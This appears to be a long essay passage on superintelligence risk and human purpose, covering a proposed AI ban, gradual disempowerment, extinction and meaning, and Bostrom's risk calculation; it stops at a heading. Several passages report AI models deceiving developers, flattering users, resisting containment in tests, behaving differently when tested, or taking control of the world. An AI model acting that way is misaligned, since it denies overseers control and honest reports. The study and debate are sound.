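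AI has also begun to do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten faults in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Bensinger's forecast that AI would be almost no help now looks too pessimistic, at least for faults that researchers already know how to measure. But he is concerned with faults that nobody can yet measure, where someone has to judge which ideas are sound. In the *TASTE* study, models were clearly worse than people at picking the better safety proposal.

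Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. Those models are far stronger than the public ones and have been hard to contain in tests, so the low rating for Mythos 5.2 is weak evidence about them. Some of the staff think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Their doubts are about existing models, which could be too dangerous to release without being able to kill everyone.

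Bad results from today's models are stronger evidence about superintelligence than good ones. If developers can't reliably stop a model from deceiving them when it is weaker than they are, they have little reason to expect success with one that is much stronger. But success with the weaker model wouldn't show that their methods would work on the stronger one. Bad results may still mislead, because some failures come from confusion that a cleverer model would avoid. Good results would become more convincing if the same methods kept working through several large increases in ability, especially in tests that the models couldn't recognise as tests. So far the evidence supports taking the risk very seriously, but not the near-certainty in the book's title.

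### A ban and a long delay

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop any research that could lead to superintelligence. Governments would monitor the powerful chips that companies use to train AI, and nobody could own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international oversight. Companies now train their leading models on tens of thousands of chips. The treaty would also ban research into training AI with fewer chips, because such research would soon make the limit largely ineffective. Countries would enforce the treaty with military strikes if all else failed, and Soares can imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if Canada had a real chance of building a superintelligence.

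The ban would still allow some AI, such as self-driving cars and narrow tools for medical research. Alexander expects it to last for decades but not forever. He reports that Yudkowsky and Soares weakly suggest using the time to make humans more intelligent, so that smarter people can work on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their supplement that humanity should build superintelligence someday.

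Collier reports that mainstream safety organisations think such rules are impossible to implement and would wreck the world economy if they were implemented. MacAskill adds that stopping the leaders could let more companies catch up, which would make the race worse if it resumed before anyone had solved alignment. Bensinger answers that a proposal can remain politically impossible only because everyone says it is.

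Others want a shorter delay. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario AI 2027, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence could well arrive by early 2028 and urges people to press AI companies and the state of California for a pause within 6 to 12 months.

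The case for stopping doesn't require extinction to be nearly certain. Bensinger compares the situation to putting your family on a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, and most people wouldn't board even at one in a hundred. The exact odds matter more for deciding what else is worth doing. If alignment is hopeless under present conditions, an engineer who works on it at an AI company is wasting her time and may be helping the company look responsible. If MacAskill is right, she may have one of the most useful jobs in the world. He also worries that people will give up if they hear that only a global ban can save them and think a ban will never happen.

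Anyone who accepts the argument can find purpose in trying to prevent extinction. Bostrom's golfers have to invent their goals, but the need to prevent extinction would exist even if nobody wanted something to do. Preventing it also depends on human effort, whereas curing disease might not once AI can do the research. On this view, questions about leisure can wait until people are safe. Soares has little interest in the future of work, and told an interviewer that he is "not really an AI job apocalypse guy".

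The work is unevenly spread, however. A senator or a chip manufacturer could make a noticeable difference, while most people can only talk to others, protest and vote. A nurse who did all three would still need other sources of purpose for most of her week.

A successful ban would give her many of those reasons back. Patients would still need nurses, and it would again make sense to train for ten years as a surgeon. But some patients would die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. If the ban lasted forty years, someone who is twenty today could have a full career, and the question of what to do when machines can do everything would fall mainly to her children.

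## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence in a rich economy

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to take control of the world from people. But people could lose control even if every AI does what its owner wants. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen slowly, as machines take over the roles that give ordinary people influence, even if the economy grows the whole time.

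Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. People partly steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The systems also need people in order to work. A government that starves its population, for instance, loses its taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to underrate how much this dependence protects people, because nobody has ever lived without it.

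AI could end the dependence without anyone intending it. If an AI makes better investment decisions than a human manager, a firm that insists on human managers will lose business to one that doesn't. Armies and ministries face similar pressure from rival countries. Kulveit and colleagues therefore treat the loss of human influence as the default, which present incentives will produce unless people make a large effort to prevent it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a similar danger, in which AI concentrates wealth and breaks democratic institutions, but calls it a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome.

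### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and wages have been about 60% for more than a century. Companies mostly make what people want because people have most of the money, and people have it largely because companies pay them to work.

Suppose an economy produces 100 and people spend 70 of it. Over the next few decades their income triples, but the economy grows a hundredfold, mainly because AI companies trade with each other. People now spend 210 out of 10,000, or about 2%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people live well but have little say in what the economy produces. It can turn into absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities, for example because AI companies have bid up the price of land.

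Someone has to direct the other 98% of spending. If the shareholders do, a small group has gained power at everyone else's expense. Kulveit and colleagues think even the shareholders may lose control, because AI companies will act too fast for anyone to supervise and owners who insist on checking will fall behind. This part of the argument is less certain, since an owner can set a company's goals without checking each decision.

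Workers also influence the economy as savers, since their pensions help to pay for new factories and data centres. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the point at which automation earns enough to pay for its own expansion. It treats this separately from what happens to jobs, so people could become less important as savers before or after they become less important as workers.

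Culture has also depended on people, because songs, religions and political ideas need someone to pass them on. An idea that ruined everyone who believed it usually died out. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy human believers. In a milder version of this future, human culture thrives but doesn't matter much. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences but who have little influence over the countries they live in.

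*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment starts with culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern everything else. It cites as evidence the claim that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. That claim is disputed, since large experiments that changed people's feeds around the 2020 American election barely affected their political attitudes.

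Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Even a dictator depends on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could run the offices, fly drones and spot protests before they start. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft, interpret and enforce laws that few voters could understand.

Influence over one system can do damage in another, so the state may not protect people from the economy, and culture may not protect them from the state. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to sway both governments and public attitudes. Even a well-meant fix can shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, it solves the problem of lost wages but makes people dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

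Abundance and catastrophe can therefore happen together, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also describes. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, who saw a 50% chance that people would gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction through pollution, war or resource depletion.

### AI revenue and oil revenue

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a government funded by AI revenue to one funded by oil. Countries with a lot of oil or minerals often have poor and badly governed populations, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that rulers who get their money from these resources gain little by educating their people.

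Imagine a country with 10 million workers who each earn $50,000 and pay 30% of it in tax. Companies pay another $20 billion, or about 12% of all tax revenue, which is close to the average for rich countries. AI then takes most of the jobs. Total wages fall by 90%, but AI companies make so much money that tax revenue nearly doubles.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | $150 billion | $15 billion |
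| Tax from companies | $20 billion | $285 billion |
| Total | $170 billion | $300 billion |
| Extra tax if better schools raise wages by 10% | $15 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Wage tax lost in a month-long general strike | $12.5 billion | $1.25 billion |

Suppose the better schools cost $10 billion a year. Before AI they pay for themselves, but afterwards they lose $8.5 billion a year. A general strike before AI costs the government 7% of its yearly income, even leaving out lost company taxes, but afterwards it costs only 0.4%. If the AI companies threaten to leave, 95% of the government's income is at risk. The government can afford the schools more easily than before, but it has less reason to build them and more reason to listen to the companies.

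Oil states show that incentives of this kind don't determine the outcome. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and neither had changed autocrats since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, wrongly includes Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in "abject poverty".

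Norway has done better still. Its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, and it has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. Drago and Laine point out that it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. They also cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already quite democratic did not. But Norway gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, so it still depends heavily on its workers.

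The evidence for the "resource curse" supports only the claim that oil money makes it easier for rulers to ignore their people. Rulers may still look after them, either because voters can remove those in power or because rulers fear an uprising. Drago and Laine think AI would weaken the second incentive, because a government with excellent surveillance and armed drones has little to fear from a crowd. AI also doesn't run out as oil does, so governments that rely on it would have less reason to develop their people's skills.

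Still, rulers who needed people have often treated them terribly, as medieval lords treated peasants. Drago and Laine reply that the treatment depends on what rulers need people for. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and this elite dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth spread more widely. Industrial countries later needed educated workers who were free to invent things. If this is right, AI could give the owners of the best machines power like that of the bronze age elite.

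### Ambition without labour

Laine, who blogs as L Rudolf L, is especially concerned about ambition. In the chapter on capital, AGI and human ambition, Drago and Laine expect money to matter more than ever, whereas Musk has suggested that it will stop mattering.

Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. An investor with a billion dollars often can't tell which engineers are brilliant, and the few who are may care more about their own project than about pay. The investor therefore has to back somebody else's company, which lets a talented person with no money become rich and powerful. AI would remove these obstacles, because anyone who can pay for the computing could run many copies of an excellent AI engineer and have them work on any project. An investment fund could launch hundreds of companies without having to find founders.

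People who start with capital would then keep their advantage, and people who start without it would lose the main way to catch up. Drago and Laine's best case is a society like Norway, but much richer and more unequal, where everyone is comfortable and hardly anyone's position changes. Someone might be powerful because an uncle once worked at OpenAI. Drago and Laine doubt that governments would reduce this inequality, because large falls in inequality have in the past come from wars, revolutions, collapsing states and plagues.

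This problem would affect more people than the very few who build great companies. A cleaner's daughter who becomes a doctor has also changed her place in the world through her own work. With a generous basic income, she might live better than a doctor does today, but nothing she learned or did would raise her above the position she was born into. People could still become the best singer in town or win respect among their friends. Drago and Laine expect politics to remain more open than most careers, because voters will probably still want human politicians.

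The rich may be less secure than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who notes that English landowners began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Today's capital owners could likewise lose power to the owners of better AI. That shift would do little to help the cleaner's daughter, because she owns neither capital nor AI.

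### Votes, property and AI advisers

One objection is that people can vote whether or not their work is needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich countries spend heavily on them, and politicians who threaten their pensions tend to lose support. But pensioners live among workers who pay for them and expect to retire too, so their example doesn't show how a government would behave if it needed nobody's work. Votes also protect people only if a leader can't ignore an election and stay in power. Leaders who try often fail because officials and soldiers refuse to cooperate. The objection is fairly strong for a country like Norway and much weaker for the many countries where elections are already a formality.

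Property would protect some people too. Like Restrepo, *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) finds that a fall in labour's share of income needn't mean lower wages, but warns of political danger if workers own little of the capital. A family with a house and a modest pension fund may live well on them and still have almost no influence over companies worth trillions.

AI might help. If everyone had an AI as capable as a government lawyer, they could understand a complicated bill, object to it and organise with others who objected. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing such AI delegates, but they don't think aligning each AI with its user is enough. Suppose two rival firms each ask an honest AI whether to replace their staff. Each is correctly told that it will go bankrupt if only the other firm does so. Both then replace their staff, even if both owners would rather keep them. The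 AIs could perhaps negotiate an agreement instead. Drago and Laine hope for something like this, but they expect AI to replace workers before it makes such large agreements possible.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios hardly resist. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but few in which a loss provokes a reaction that reverses it. Real societies have strikes, new parties and moral panics. People also act on what they expect, as when customers rush to withdraw their money from a bank they fear will fail. Jedlička thinks the largest upheaval could therefore come before advanced AI, as people act in anticipation of it.

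This is a good criticism of any forecast of a smooth decline, and most Americans already say they want humans to stay in control. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both the law and public opinion. The timing of resistance also matters a great deal, because it works best while workers still have something to withhold.

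### Models and measurements from 2026

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models how a government might respond to such resistance. The government acts for the owners of capital, which workers may revolt and seize. It can slow automation, share the proceeds through public services, or repress the workers. Repression costs a fixed share of output, while the cost of keeping workers content rises as automation reduces their income.

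For example, suppose repression always costs 10% of output. Public services worth 4% might be enough to prevent a revolt when workers still earn half of all income, but 15% might be needed when they earn a tenth. The government would then switch to repression, so it could automate further without fearing a revolt. In the model, capital growth eventually leads to this result unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. If the country starts as a democracy, owners become more likely to back a coup as capital grows.

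The result depends on what makes people revolt. In the model, the reward for a successful revolt grows with the profits that workers could seize, so a comfortable life doesn't prevent a revolt if the owners are getting far richer. Real people with good homes and medicine might not risk their lives to take a billionaire's shares. If comfort were enough to prevent a revolt, sharing would take a smaller fraction of output as the economy grew, and could easily cost less than repression. Governments have responded in both ways. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Mexico repressed miners who feared losing their jobs to machines, while American authorities compensated coal miners after the strikes of 1902 and 1943.

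There is also some evidence on how individuals give up influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the AI might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or make personal decisions for them. Some users asked Claude for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, then came back for the next message. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

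Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only reflect a change in which users sent feedback. Users also rated these conversations higher than average, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people don't have to be forced to hand over control. But letting an AI write your love letters is much less serious than losing control of the government, and nobody has yet measured how one might lead to the other.

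### Work as bargaining power

Jahoda's list of what a job provides besides pay, such as company and a daily routine, leaves out the power that comes from being able to refuse to work. If a hospital's nurses walk out, its managers have to talk to them, and a government that wants healthy workers has a reason to keep the hospital open. The nurses have this power whether or not they enjoy the work or need the money.

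A basic income doesn't replace the bargaining power people get from their work. A nurse who lives on a payment from the state can complain if the state cuts it, but she can't withhold anything the state needs, and a higher payment wouldn't change that. She is in the same position as a spouse with no income or a Gulf citizen with a government job, who may live very well, but only as long as someone else chooses to pay.

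People could still pursue their private aims, but there would be little point in campaigning to save a library if those who decide had no reason to listen. Unlike in Bostrom's solved world, practical problems would remain, but people could no longer affect them. Someone who never cared about politics might not notice this loss of influence for years.

If the argument is right, people have a good deal to do now, while most of the world still runs on human work. Drago and Laine tell officials to plan for mass automation, and they encourage ambitious young people to start companies that keep humans economically useful. Most people can't start a company, but many of them can join a union, vote or press for a public stake in AI while employers and governments still need them.

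### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They and others suggest several partial remedies:

- Governments could track how much influence people have left. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how hard laws are to understand.
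- Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Such rules cost money, so firms will try to evade them, and countries without them may pull ahead.
- Citizens could own part of the AI economy. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) discusses giving everyone a stake in shares, much as Altman proposed. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), paying the tax revenue straight to citizens reduces inequality most, while saving it in a public fund gives the country a lasting share of ownership.
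- Developers could build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. Drago and Laine accept that this only buys time. Later, they hope, each person will own AI agents that follow their judgement and earn them an income.
- Democracies could speed up their courts and parliaments, reform campaign finance and write a right to basic necessities into their constitutions.

Drago and Laine also want better defences against engineered diseases, cyberattacks and rogue AI. They fear that after a disaster, frightened governments would put all advanced AI under one authority, which would then have little reason to care about anyone else. For the same reason, they oppose proposals for a global body with the power to halt AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would require strong international control of chips, so it could prevent a catastrophe caused by rogue AI but make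 this concentration of power more likely. But while the treaty lasted, it would also stop the AI that threatens people's jobs, and so preserve their bargaining power. Which effect is larger depends on whether anyone could stop the treaty's enforcers from building the technology themselves.

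## Expecting extinction: what it does to people's projects

Someone who loses all influence over a rich society can still expect it to outlive them, but someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast has to decide what is worth doing if nobody will be around afterwards. Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, took up this question without reference to AI in *The Afterlife* (2012). By "afterlife" he means other people going on living after one's own death. The lectures became the core of his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), which also contains comments by four other philosophers and his replies.

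### Doomsday and infertility

Suppose you knew that you would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks hardly anyone would be indifferent to this, even though they would not live to see it. So people must care about more than their own experiences. He also doubts that anyone would weigh the end of love and joy against the end of torture and pain before deciding how to feel, because people want the particular things they value to last.

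One obvious reason for dismay is that the asteroid would kill everyone you love who outlived you. To remove that reason, Scheffler borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no woman has given birth for more than 25 years. Nobody dies early, but humanity will disappear when the last people die of old age. In the novel, apathy is widespread, and the government opens pornography shops to keep people interested in sex in case fertility returns. Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to do them and care less how they went.

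Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and most of us don't treat that as a catastrophe. Yet most of us would call the infertile world a catastrophe, even though the same people die at the same ages and the only difference is that nobody replaces them. Scheffler concludes that in one respect the existence of strangers who haven't been born matters more to us than our own survival, because more of what we care about depends on it.

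A simpler explanation is that the last generation would have nobody to look after them in old age. Scheffler replies that people would still be horrified if robots could provide all the care. Another explanation is that people had grown up expecting humanity to continue. He thinks those who had always known they were the last would lack confidence in their activities from the start. This claim is much harder to judge, since people can get used to a great deal if they have never known anything else.

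### What loses its point

Scheffler's main example is cancer research. Expecting extinction would undermine it because success may be a long way off, and because a cure matters mostly for the many people it would help over a long time. Pursuing a goal you can't reach is pointless, but Scheffler is more interested in the fact that researchers happily pursue a cure they don't expect to live to see. The prospect of their own deaths doesn't undermine the project the way the prospect of everyone else's would.

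The example is a little weaker than he suggests. A twenty-year-old who heard about the asteroid might have sixty years left, and a cure found in ten years would help people for the next fifty. The news would destroy the case for slow, basic research but might strengthen the case for treatments that are nearly ready.

Other projects depend on the future in different ways. A novelist may write partly for readers who aren't born yet. Someone who teaches a dying language wants it to survive, and someone who campaigns for a nation's independence wants the nation to last. Scheffler suspects that even reading *The Catcher in the Rye* or eating an excellent meal might become less rewarding, because we think of a good life as having a place in a longer human history. He admits this is more speculative.

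People who expected extinction would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship would still matter to them, though friends who had lost interest in everything else might have less to share. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly square never mattered outside the game, so extinction can't make it matter less. But Scheffler thinks people enjoy games partly as a rest from things that matter, and they might not want that rest if little else mattered.

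### Wolf's reply and the Alvy Singer problem

The philosopher Susan Wolf gave the most hopeful of the printed comments. According to a review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks the news would disorient people at first, but that they should in time "snap out of it". They could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".

Wolf bases her argument on Alvy Singer, who as a boy in the film *Annie Hall* refuses to do his homework because the universe will one day break apart. This seems silly when the end is billions of years away, but Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were coming soon after his own death. Wolf argues instead that if the certainty of extinction doesn't make homework pointless, an earlier date shouldn't either, provided Alvy has time to use what he learns.

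Scheffler suggests that people can't connect billions of years with their daily lives. This may explain why they feel differently about the two dates, but it doesn't show that they should. In *Death and the Afterlife*, Lerner (2015) quotes Scheffler's reply to the critics: "I do not claim to have a solution to the Alvy Singer problem".

Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* extends the problem to every earlier generation. If a life can be worthwhile only if worthwhile lives come after it, then the last generation's lives aren't worthwhile, so neither are their parents', and so on back to the first humans. The review compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which can pay out only while new people keep joining.

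This is a good reason to reject the claim that all value depends on the future, but a much weaker reason to reject the claim that the value of some projects does. Cancer research might be pointless for the last generation but not for the generation before, whose work would help the last one. Scheffler's argument is strongest for projects like cancer research and weakest for books and meals.

Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, another of the commentators, also questioned whether the argument reveals any limit to human selfishness. If extinction would make my life feel empty, I have a selfish reason to want humanity to continue, and a few more generations might be enough for me. According to Boston Review, Scheffler answered that the word "egoism" matters little, because people would still turn out to be surprisingly dependent on strangers. That seems right, but people can depend on something, such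 as oxygen, without caring about it more than they care about their children. The review proposes a fairer comparison, in which you can save everyone you love from a bomb that will go off in an hour, but only if humanity ends after they have died naturally, and plenty of people would choose to save their families.

### How people should react

Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, accepts that people might despair but denies that they generally should. His example is Alice, an artist who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night show. Guests may not photograph it or discuss it with anyone who wasn't there, and it will melt by dawn. Halfway through the carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will enjoy the sculpture as much as she expected, so it is hard to see why it should be worth less.

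Timmerman thinks most people's projects are more like Alice's than like cancer research, since they mainly benefit people already alive. A bus driver, a hairdresser and a nurse could carry on much as before. People with long-term projects could take up others and might lose little overall. He assumes that society wouldn't collapse, which is a large assumption. He also assumes that people can switch projects, but a scientist who has spent twenty years on one protein may not easily find a substitute.

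He still thinks people could reasonably lament the end of humanity even if it made nobody's life worse. In *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, Metz (2016) argues that people's attachment to humanity's future gives them a reason to do so, whether or not they contribute to that future. A retired man who no longer works on anything can be attached to humanity much as he is to a football club, and be sorry to think of either ending after he dies.

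### What changes if the living die too

Scheffler imagines that you live out your life, to isolate one kind of loss. Extinction by AI would also kill people now living. A woman of 25 who expects it in ten years expects to die at 35, along with her parents and friends. It is obvious why that is bad. Scheffler's argument explains the narrower matter of why a childless man of 90 might mind too.

An early extinction date also ruins many projects that survive in Scheffler's cases. In an infertile world, training for ten years as a surgeon would still make sense, because people would need operations for decades. If everyone dies in the tenth year, the surgeon never gets to work. Wolf's advice to Alvy also depends on his having time to use what he learns from his homework.

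| Activity | People live out their lives, but nobody follows | Everyone dies in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Relieving severe pain | Keeps its point | Keeps its point |
| Dinner with friends | Mostly keeps its point | Mostly keeps its point |
| A sculpture for one night | Keeps it, on Timmerman's view | Keeps it, on Timmerman's view |
| Ten years of surgical training | Keeps most of its point | Loses nearly all of it |
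| Research that may cure cancer in thirty years | Loses much of its point | Loses nearly all of it |
| A novel for later generations | Loses much of its point | Loses nearly all of it |

The table treats extinction as certain, but few people who fear AI think it is. Suppose that extinction will either come within ten years or not at all. A student would lose 10 units of value during surgical training, through lost income and sleep, and the career afterwards would give her 30 more than the alternative. If she puts the risk of extinction at 5%, the expected benefit of the career is 28.5. At 60% it is 12, which is still more than she would lose by training, so she should start. She should do something else only if she puts the risk above about 67%. A person can therefore think extinction more likely than not and still have good reason to enrol, if she wants the career enough.

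AI also differs from the asteroid because people might be able to stop it. Scheffler thinks that recognising how much we depend on future people should make us more willing to protect them from threats such as climate change and nuclear weapons.

Finally, Scheffler considers in a footnote whether we might find some consolation in being replaced by a new species of nonhuman persons. He thinks we might, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but doubts that we'd find it as good as our own survival. In her comment in the book, *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?*, Seana Shiffrin asks whether people want to preserve particular things or the practice of valuing things at all. If it is the practice, machines that cared about music or justice could in principle continue it. But Scheffler conceded in his replies that even human successors might not help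 if their values were "thoroughly and irredeemably depraved", and killing everyone would be evidence that the machines' values were bad.

### How people behave when they expect disaster

These arguments depend on guesses about how people would react, and Lerner complains that Scheffler cites no psychological research. Nobody has studied a population that knew it was the last, but there is some evidence about people who feared they were.

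The economist Joel Slemrod studied whether fear of nuclear war affects saving. In 1986 he compared America's saving rate with the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. Americans tended to save less when the clock was closer to midnight. In a 1990 study of rich countries, he found that the private saving rate was about 4 percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 points higher.

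That is too large to be the direct effect of fear on those people. Suppose a country saves 10% of its income. If another tenth of its people, with average incomes and savings, came to expect war and stopped saving, the rate would fall to 9%, whereas Slemrod's estimate implies 6%. Either the fear also affects many people who don't call war likely, or the countries differed in other ways that affect saving, such as pensions.

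*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1993) used a survey of individual Americans as the Cold War was ending, rather than a comparison of countries. People who thought nuclear war had become less likely tended to report saving more. This fits the theory better, but it is still a correlation, and something else, such as a pay rise, could lead people both to save more and to feel more optimistic about the world.

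The best-known survey on climate change is by Hickman and colleagues (2021), who questioned 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried, and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. More than half (56%) agreed that humanity is doomed, and 39% said they were hesitant to have children. The survey can't show that climate fears cause the distress, since an anxious person may worry about the climate but be distressed for other reasons. Hesitancy at 20 is also a weak guide to how many children someone will have by 35. Birth rates can be high even when catastrophe threatens, as in 1957, when the American baby boom peaked and the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile.

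Stronger evidence comes from people who learn that they themselves will probably die early. Each child of a parent with Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease, has a 50% chance of getting it. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who started with the same risk but learned different things about whether they had the disease. Those who expected shorter lives got less education and job training. A 10% fall in life expectancy was associated with a fall of about 4% in college attendance.

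This study comes much closer to showing a cause, because the disease is inherited by chance. It suggests that people shorten their plans, though by less than we might expect from a simple calculation. But they expect a long illness in a world that continues, so the study is about losing one's own future, not the loss Scheffler describes.

Evidence on how expecting extinction from AI affects people's projects is mostly anecdotal. In August 2025, Forbes reported on students who had left Harvard and MIT because of AI, including one who feared it might kill her before she graduated. She took up another project, working for the Center for AI Safety. Soares told Fortune in 2026 that he hadn't added to his retirement account in a decade. These are extreme cases, and better data would be hard to interpret, because a student who drops out may expect extinction or may expect to survive in a world where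 nobody will hire her. Both expectations give people a reason to study and save less.

### Advice from people who expected the worst

In his 1948 essay *On Living in an Atomic Age*, C. S. Lewis told readers to live as they would have lived during the plague or the Viking raids. They were all going to die anyway, he argued, and the bomb only added one more way to die. If the bomb came, he wanted them to be doing "sensible and human things", such as teaching, bathing the children or playing darts with friends.

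Scheffler's work exposes a gap in this reasoning. A plague victim could expect someone to bring in the next harvest, so the fact that we all die doesn't show that extinction is nothing new. Lewis was also a Christian who believed in life after death, and Scheffler says his own claims are mainly about people who don't. But Lewis's advice is better than his argument for it, because almost everything on his list would still be mostly worth doing even if the world ended next week.

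Yudkowsky gave very different advice in *MIRI Announces New "Death With Dignity" Strategy* (2022), which he posted on April Fools' Day, though hardly anyone took it entirely as a joke. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment, and that people should aim to help humanity die with more dignity by improving its chances of survival. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling any tiny chance earns about one point.

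On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as raising it from 1% to 2%, although the second increase is ten times as large. The scale is therefore a poor way to decide how much effort the world should make, but it may help a person keep working when success looks very unlikely. Yudkowsky also warned against desperate, unethical schemes. People who think everyone is about to die can justify almost anything to themselves, and fraud or violence would probably make others less likely to cooperate to prevent extinction.

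Working on prevention doesn't require constant gloom, just as a fire crew can take fires seriously and still joke on the way back to the station. In *Detach the Grim-o-Meter* (2015), Soares argued that people shouldn't let their mood track the state of the world. No one can feel bad in proportion to all the world's trouble, and a person who tries will be miserable without being any more useful.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects AI to be very dangerous, gives advice on everyday decisions in *Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023). He tells readers to keep up a normal life and to avoid choices that would ruin them if the world carries on. He thinks they should still have children if they want them.

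Working to prevent extinction is the only response that could save anybody, though few people can make a career of it. Its main danger is that someone stakes all their purpose on a cause they may lose and neglects friendships that would have been worthwhile either way.

People who carry on with ordinary good things, such as dinners and darts, lose very little if the forecast of extinction is wrong, and those things will still have been good if it is right. But as a complete answer, carrying on suits people who can do nothing about the danger. An AI developer who expected his work to kill his children would not be acting sensibly if he bathed them every evening and kept building it during the day.

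Shortening one's plans is the riskiest response because it leaves people worse off if extinction doesn't come. A man who empties his pension at 30 to travel will be glad he did if the world ends when he is 40, but he will be poor if it doesn't. Small changes are much easier to defend, such as visiting his parents this year instead of next, or choosing a two-year course over an eight-year one when he likes them about equally. A student who takes a year's leave can come back, but one who spends her savings and insults her professors probably can't.

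Having a child doesn't fit this rule, because waiting can be as hard to undo as going ahead. A woman of 35 who waits ten years to see whether the world ends will probably have lost the chance to have a child, even if the world survives. A child born now might live only a few years, and some would-be parents couldn't bear to plan for that. Others would say that a short, happy childhood is still worth having, as most parents who have lost a young child would say of that child's life.

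## Bostrom's calculation of how much risk abundance is worth

Most people can only plan around the risk from AI, but somebody will decide whether the world takes it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk would be worth taking for the people now alive. *Deep Utopia* supposed that superintelligence had gone well, whereas this working paper allows for the chance that it kills everyone. He finds that, on some assumptions, people would live longer on average if someone launched superintelligence tomorrow, even with a 95% chance that it would kill everyone.

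### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient who will probably die within months without it. The operation might kill the patient, but if it works they gain many healthy years. Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence instead to Russian roulette, which a healthy person has no reason to play. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". In his account death is already the default, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive is on course to die too, though not all at once.

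Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. He thinks these matter, but wants to make some simpler points first.

### The simple model

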